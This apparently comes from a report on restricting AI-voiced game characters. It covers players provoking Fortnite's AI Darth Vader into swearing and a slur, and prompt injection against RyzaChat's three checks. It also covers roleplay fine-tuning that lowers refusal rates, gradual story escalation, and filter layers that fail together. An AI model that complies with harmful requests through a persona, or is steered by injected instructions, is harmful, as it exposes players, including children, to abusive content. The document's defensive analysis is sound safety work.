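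Such a test wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could take several thousand saved games, stop each at one turn, and generate the next passage with an unrestricted model, with the same model and a filter, and with a restricted version of the model. People who didn't know which system had written a passage would judge whether it broke a written rule and whether it responded to what the player had just done. The second judgement is essential because a restricted model can leave out a kiss the player asked for without openly refusing, and only a reader who knows about the request will notice.

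Three thousand acceptable passages would be enough to measure a false positive rate of 3% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Measuring how many unsuitable passages a filter misses would take more work. If 0.2% of a restricted model's passages are unsuitable, researchers would have to generate about 100,000 passages to find 200 unsuitable ones. They could save effort by having people read only the passages flagged by at least one of several guards, plus a random sample of the rest, and then reweighting the results.

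Some text suitable for testing filters is already public. The FIREBALL records contain millions of messages from real games, so researchers could run filters over them and count the false positives. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that more than a third of over 500,000 ChatGPT conversations involved generating fiction, including roleplay and erotica, and they released those conversations. For *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation systems on transcripts of real therapy sessions, and researchers could do the same with game transcripts.

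The hardest part may be agreeing on which passages are acceptable. If one reader thinks a barmaid's wink is fine for a 12-year-old and another doesn't, no filter or model can satisfy both. At least two people should therefore label each passage, and researchers should report how often the readers disagree.

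## Which restrictions hold when players push against them?

A filter that makes few mistakes with ordinary players may still fail against someone trying to beat it. Some players want a sex scene, and others think it would be funny to make a famous character swear. A story can also weaken a restriction even when nobody intends it, because playing a villain or continuing a long, darkening plot may lead the model to write text it would not have written at the start.

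A restriction's average error rate is a poor guide to how well it holds when players try to break it. Suppose a restriction stops 99% of attempts to make a character swear, and a player tries 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the game ends the conversation after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. But once somebody posts a wording that works, other players can copy it, and the 99% rate won't apply again until the developer fixes the fault.

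### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader, the villain of the Star Wars films, to Fortnite on 16 May 2025. According to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), the first player to recruit Vader could talk to him, taking turns with their teammates. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his lines, and a model from ElevenLabs spoke them in the voice of the late James Earl Jones, with the approval of the actor's family.

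By 8:30 that morning, people were sharing a clip of the streamer Loserfruit swearing at Vader while demanding to know what food he ate. According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader and—surprise—players immediately tricked him*, Vader repeated the swear word and added that "such vulgarity does not become you". Forty minutes later, another user posted a clip of Vader using a homophobic slur.

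Epic had put restrictions in three places: Gemini's adjustable safety settings, system instructions and filters. Epic told Game File, for *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, that its team had built the instructions and filters to stop replies that broke its rules or might harm players. Someone who examined the game's code found prohibitions on romantic and sexual language, politics, child exploitation and other subjects.

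Vader swore while telling the player off. A model can follow an instruction to disapprove of bad language and still quote it. The output filter should have caught the word anyway, but it may have matched only whole words and not had the form Vader used on its list.

The slur probably had a different cause. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reproduces Epic's public reply that Vader had been answering a prompt about "carcinogens". The word was presumably British slang for cigarettes, which is a slur in America. If so, a model could have used it without insult in a sentence about smoking, and a classifier that judged the meaning might have allowed it. A word list would have blocked the word in either sense, which would be a mistake in a novel set in London but would do no harm in Fortnite.

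According to Nintendo Wire, Epic said it pushed a hotfix (a small change to a running game) within 30 minutes of the swearing. It didn't say which layer it had changed. Half an hour is enough time to edit a word list or the instructions, but hardly enough to retrain and test another company's model. The first fix may already have been in place when the slur clip appeared, since a fix for one swear word would not have stopped a different word. The player could also have recorded the clip before the fix.

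Epic also made Vader eventually leave the squad if a player kept trying to make him break the rules, and that player could not recruit him again in the same session. This is a sensible way to limit the number of attempts, but it doesn't stop a trick that works the first time.

The other measure was a parental control. Players under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader, according to WDWNT's *Epic Games Adds Darth Vader Coversational AI Feature to Fortnite* (2025). Permission didn't make Vader's language any milder. A parent who agreed that morning had little reason to expect slurs from a Disney-licensed character. Since a whole team shared one Vader, a child who hadn't provoked him could presumably still hear his answer to a teammate who had.

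The clips show that all three layers failed on some provocations, but they don't show how often, because people rarely post attempts that don't work. Game File described an internet "loaded with people testing what they can make Vader say". The clips also show that a ten-year-old could get past the layers, since Loserfruit only swore and asked a question.

### Characters written by strangers

Within days of the incident, Epic announced that people who build games inside Fortnite would get the same technology. TechSpot warned that their characters could go off-script as Vader had. The tool, then called the Persona Device, was due later in 2025, but Epic did not release it until April 2026, as an experimental feature called "conversations".

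At first, creators could test their characters but not publish them. Epic lifted that restriction in July, when conversations left the experimental stage, according to its *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes*.

Creators who publish their own characters can also push against restrictions. Epic controlled Vader's instructions, but a creator who wants a foul-mouthed pirate can ask for one in the character's description, and so may have more influence than a player does. *Beware of Your Po!* gives a rough idea of that influence. It added unsafe guidelines to the system prompt of Llama 3 8B, and the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 91.4% to 63.3%.

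Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) dates Epic's ban on romantic-partner personas to 16 April, the day the experimental version came out. The same update banned characters designed to give medical or mental health guidance and any attempt to bypass the safety systems.

The ban on romantic partners is easier to enforce than a ban on sexual conversation would be, because a moderator can usually recognise a virtual girlfriend from her description. It also excludes the characters most likely to lead players towards sexual text. But the ban applies only to creators, so players can still flirt with other characters, such as a blacksmith, and the model and filters then have to handle the conversation.

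Epic has also stopped creators from rewriting some of its best-known characters. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* lists 17 characters with fixed personalities, including the banana character Peely. A creator can't instruct Peely to be obscene, although a player can still try to provoke him. The persona tool isn't available for islands built around outside brands. Epic gives no reason, but the owners of those brands were presumably wary after the Vader incident.

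Clearing the model's session after every round also prevents players from gradually coaxing a character into a sexual relationship over many rounds. This suits a short match but would ruin a long roleplaying game, where players expect characters to remember what they've done.

Epic Games' privacy policy limits what the company can learn when players get past its restrictions, because it keeps a text log only when a player reports a character. A player who gets a character to swear is more likely to share a clip than to report it, so Epic depends on offended teammates and social media to find these failures. Storing every conversation would reveal more of them, but Epic would then be keeping records of what children say.

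### Ryza's three checks

A Japanese game released in 2026 had a more elaborate arrangement than Vader's, and players got round that too. In RyzaChat:AI, made by the company SpiralAI, players talk to Ryza, the heroine of a series of fantasy games called Atelier. Zotomayor (2026), in *Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs*, describes three checks:

1. A "Game Master AI" breaks down the player's message and removes inappropriate words before passing it on.
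2. The model that plays Ryza has instructions to avoid subjects unrelated to her or her world.
3. The game removes Ryza's reply if it contains anything inappropriate.

The game also keeps inappropriate content out of the character's memory. This is a good precaution because it could prevent the problem at Character.AI, where a filter removed a message but the character continued the roleplay.

Players get past these checks with prompt injection, writing a message so that the model treats part of it as new instructions. SpiralAI had already complained about this after the game launched in Japan. Zotomayor's *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* reports that some people had forced Ryza to give explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies. SpiralAI reminded players that its terms of service prohibited this and threatened action in serious cases.

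The warning evidently didn't stop players from getting past the existing screening, so on 29 September 2026 SpiralAI announced that it would limit what players could type, starting with an update to the model in October. It said it was also considering a maximum message length. SpiralAI said it was concerned about damage to the character and the series, and Zotomayor mentions no complaint about children.

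SpiralAI also objected to forged screenshots of the game and began asking websites to remove them. The forgeries make it hard to judge from social media how often the screening failed.

A maximum message length leaves less room for elaborate false instructions. It would not have helped with Vader, who swore in response to a short spoken question, and players can split an instruction across several messages. It also restricts honest players who like to write long, detailed actions. Limiting players to a menu of prewritten lines would protect a game much better, but then nobody could talk freely to Ryza, which is the reason to play.

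### Playing a villain

Playing a villain may make a model less restrained. The clips of Vader swearing are weak evidence for this, since he disapproved of the swearing, but experiments provide better evidence. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that early studies found a negative persona could make a model much more toxic, while just telling it to play a positive one gave limited protection. A studio therefore can't rely on describing an innkeeper as kind and wholesome to prevent toxic dialogue.

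Safety fell on average among the fine-tuned characters in *Beware of Your Po!*, but their refusal rates varied widely. The model trained to play Freddy Krueger, the murderer in a series of horror films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests. Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, Stephen Hawking 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94.0%.

Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken safety training, as Maini and colleagues found with school mathematics, so the role can't explain the whole decline. But the researchers trained every character from the same base model in the same way, so fine-tuning alone would not explain the gap of 70 percentage points between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine. Differences in the style and subject of the characters' training texts may explain some of that gap.

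A model can also produce harmful content when it plays a hero. In the paper's opening example, the model plays Po, the amiable hero of *Kung Fu Panda* named in the title, and uses his playful manner to justify something harmful. A filter that relied on a hostile tone would miss that.

The researchers' remedy, called SaRFT, treats the riskiest training examples differently for each character. It compares how two sets of instructions change the probability of a reply y to a message x:

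s_role = log(π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

s_unsafe = log(π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_ref is the probability that the original model gives the reply with no instructions, π_role is the probability when the instructions describe the character, and π_unsafe is the probability when they also tell the model to be unsafe. If the role instructions double the probability of a reply and the unsafe ones quadruple it, the scores are log 2 and log 4. SaRFT classes this example as harmful because the second score is higher. It classed 40% of Freddy Krueger's examples and 20% of Hawking's as harmful.

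The model then learns the role from all the examples, but training penalizes it whenever its predictions on the harmful ones move away from the original model's. It can therefore learn to boast like Gaston while keeping more of its original caution.

The table gives average results for ten characters, all based on Llama 3 8B. The last column covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. ROSE is an existing method that changes how a fine-tuned model picks its words during generation.

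| Version of the model | Roleplaying score | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before roleplay training | 21.5 | 95.1% | 78.8% |
| Ordinary roleplay training | 26.6 | 73.0% | 46.1% |
| SaRFT | 26.9 | 87.1% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training with ROSE | 23.7 | 94.5% | 72.2% |

SaRFT restored about two-thirds of the lost refusals of plain requests and half of the lost refusals of jailbreaks, without making the roleplaying worse. ROSE restored more refusals but lost over half of the improvement in roleplaying. A studio making a game for young children might accept that tradeoff, but one selling a horror game probably would not.

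Every version did worse against jailbreaks than against plain requests. Even the original model, which refused 95.1% of plain requests, complied with about one jailbreak in five. Training reduces how often a model complies with requests it should refuse, but a determined player can use jailbreaks to undo part of that reduction.

Two other models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, became slightly better at resisting jailbreaks after ordinary roleplay training. The researchers think this is because some of the attacks used coded text, which the training had made the models worse at decoding. A studio should not rely on that weakness as a safeguard.

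These experiments used models with at most nine billion parameters and tested them with requests for harmful help. A model that would explain a crime in Freddy Krueger's voice won't necessarily swear at a child or write a sex scene. The results are good evidence that roleplay training can weaken restraint, and that some characters weaken it more than others, but they don't measure how often restrictions fail in any particular game.

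*Beyond Refusal Patterns* proposes using the same effect for protection by fine-tuning a model to adopt a safe role permanently. This could work well for a game with one friendly guide, but it is harder for a game master, which also has to speak for the villain. The most promising version would train the model to be a responsible narrator who can voice a murderer, as a parent does when reading a frightening story aloud.

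### Long stories

The roleplay experiments measured refusals of harmful requests, but a story can also put pressure on a restriction gradually, without any single provocative message from the player. For example, a player's knight might be captured, then threatened, then tortured, with each passage slightly more graphic than the last. The model continues from the recent story, so each step is only a small change from the text before it.

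A filter that scores each passage alone has an advantage here because it applies the same standard to the 200th passage as to the first. But it can misjudge a passage that depends on earlier context, such as a kiss involving a character whom the story established as 14 an hour ago.

The game can give the filter a short record of such facts, including every character's age, instead of the whole story. It can also write a fresh summary at the end of each chapter and continue from that, which removes pages of graphic description from the model's context. This is a less drastic version of Epic's reset after each round. The player would lose some detail, but characters such as the innkeeper would still remember important events like the fire.

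### When layers fail together

Developers usually respond to these problems by both restricting the model and filtering its output. Epic and SpiralAI did this, and players still got past both safeguards. That doesn't show the combination is useless, since nobody knows how many attempts it stopped.

A second layer helps less if it fails on the same provocations as the first. Suppose the model produces prohibited text in response to 10% of provocations, and the filter, tested separately, misses 10% of prohibited text. If the failures are independent, 1% of provocations get past both. If the filter misses exactly the passages that the model produces, all 10% get through. Real systems probably fall in between.

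Layers tend to fail on the same content when they were trained on similar text. If a euphemism is too rare or too new for the storytelling model to treat as sexual, a guard model built from the same base model may miss it too. Using one model for both jobs costs less but makes shared failures more likely.

A guard model and the storyteller can also fail together if both read the player's text, because a prompt injection aimed at the storyteller may also change the guard's verdict. SpiralAI's first check faces this risk because it is a language model that reads the player's text. A word list doesn't follow instructions, so prompt injection can't change how it works. A classifier that sees only the finished reply is also hard to instruct, although the player may get the storyteller to disguise the reply.

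Another cause is a gap in the rules. If a studio writes its system prompt and its guard's policy from the same list of forbidden subjects, neither will cover a subject that the list leaves out.

When a character speaks aloud, both layers may check the text rather than the speech players hear. Vader's model wrote text and a second model turned it into sound, so an oddly spelled swear word could pass every check on the text and still be pronounced clearly. A studio could transcribe the audio and check the transcript before playing it, but this would make the pause before each reply longer.

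In *chakoshi Fine*, Arai, Matsui and colleagues present a guardrail that uses an independent check for each risk, rather than one model for all of them, so that one check may catch what another misses. It detected risks more accurately than the commercial products they compared it with, and it made no statistically significant difference to how well people completed simulated office tasks. However, office tasks rarely involve fictional violence such as sword fights, and in a fantasy game several independent checks would create more chances to block something innocent.

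For a game, it seems best to combine layers with different weaknesses. A model trained to avoid sexual scenes can take meaning into account and keep the story moving, a word list can catch obscenities the model repeats back to a player, and a separate classifier can check the finished passage without reading the player's instructions. The combination still has gaps, but a single trick is less likely to get past every layer.

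### How quickly each layer can be repaired

Some provocations will succeed, so a studio also needs to be able to repair the damage quickly. If 1,000 players an hour copy a trick from a popular clip, about 500 will succeed if the repair takes half an hour, and 48,000 if it takes two days.

A word list is the quickest layer to change but also the narrowest, because a new entry doesn't block the next word players try.

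A developer can edit the system prompt just as quickly, and one edit may cover a whole kind of behaviour. For example, an instruction never to repeat a player's bad language might have prevented Vader's first lapse, whichever word the player used. But the effect is harder to predict, as the safety reminder in Khoo and colleagues' test showed. The developer should try the new instructions on the original provocation, variations of it and plenty of ordinary conversation, which could take the rest of the day.

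Retraining the model is the slowest fix, but it can have the widest effect because the model may learn to avoid the whole type of scene. A studio that rents its model may have to wait for the supplier to retrain it. Epic now hosts its own models, so it may no longer have to wait.

SpiralAI responded more slowly than Epic. It announced its input limits at the end of September but tied them to the October model update, so for at least a day, and possibly weeks, players knew that the old screening was still in place. SpiralAI could probably have introduced a temporary word list or a lower limit on message length sooner, though either would have been crude.

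These repairs work best in sequence. The studio can block the exact words within minutes, improve the instructions the same day, and add the provocation to the examples for the next round of training. If the problem is serious, it can switch the character off in the meantime. It should also keep every successful provocation and rerun them all after each change, because a new model may bring back a fault fixed months earlier.
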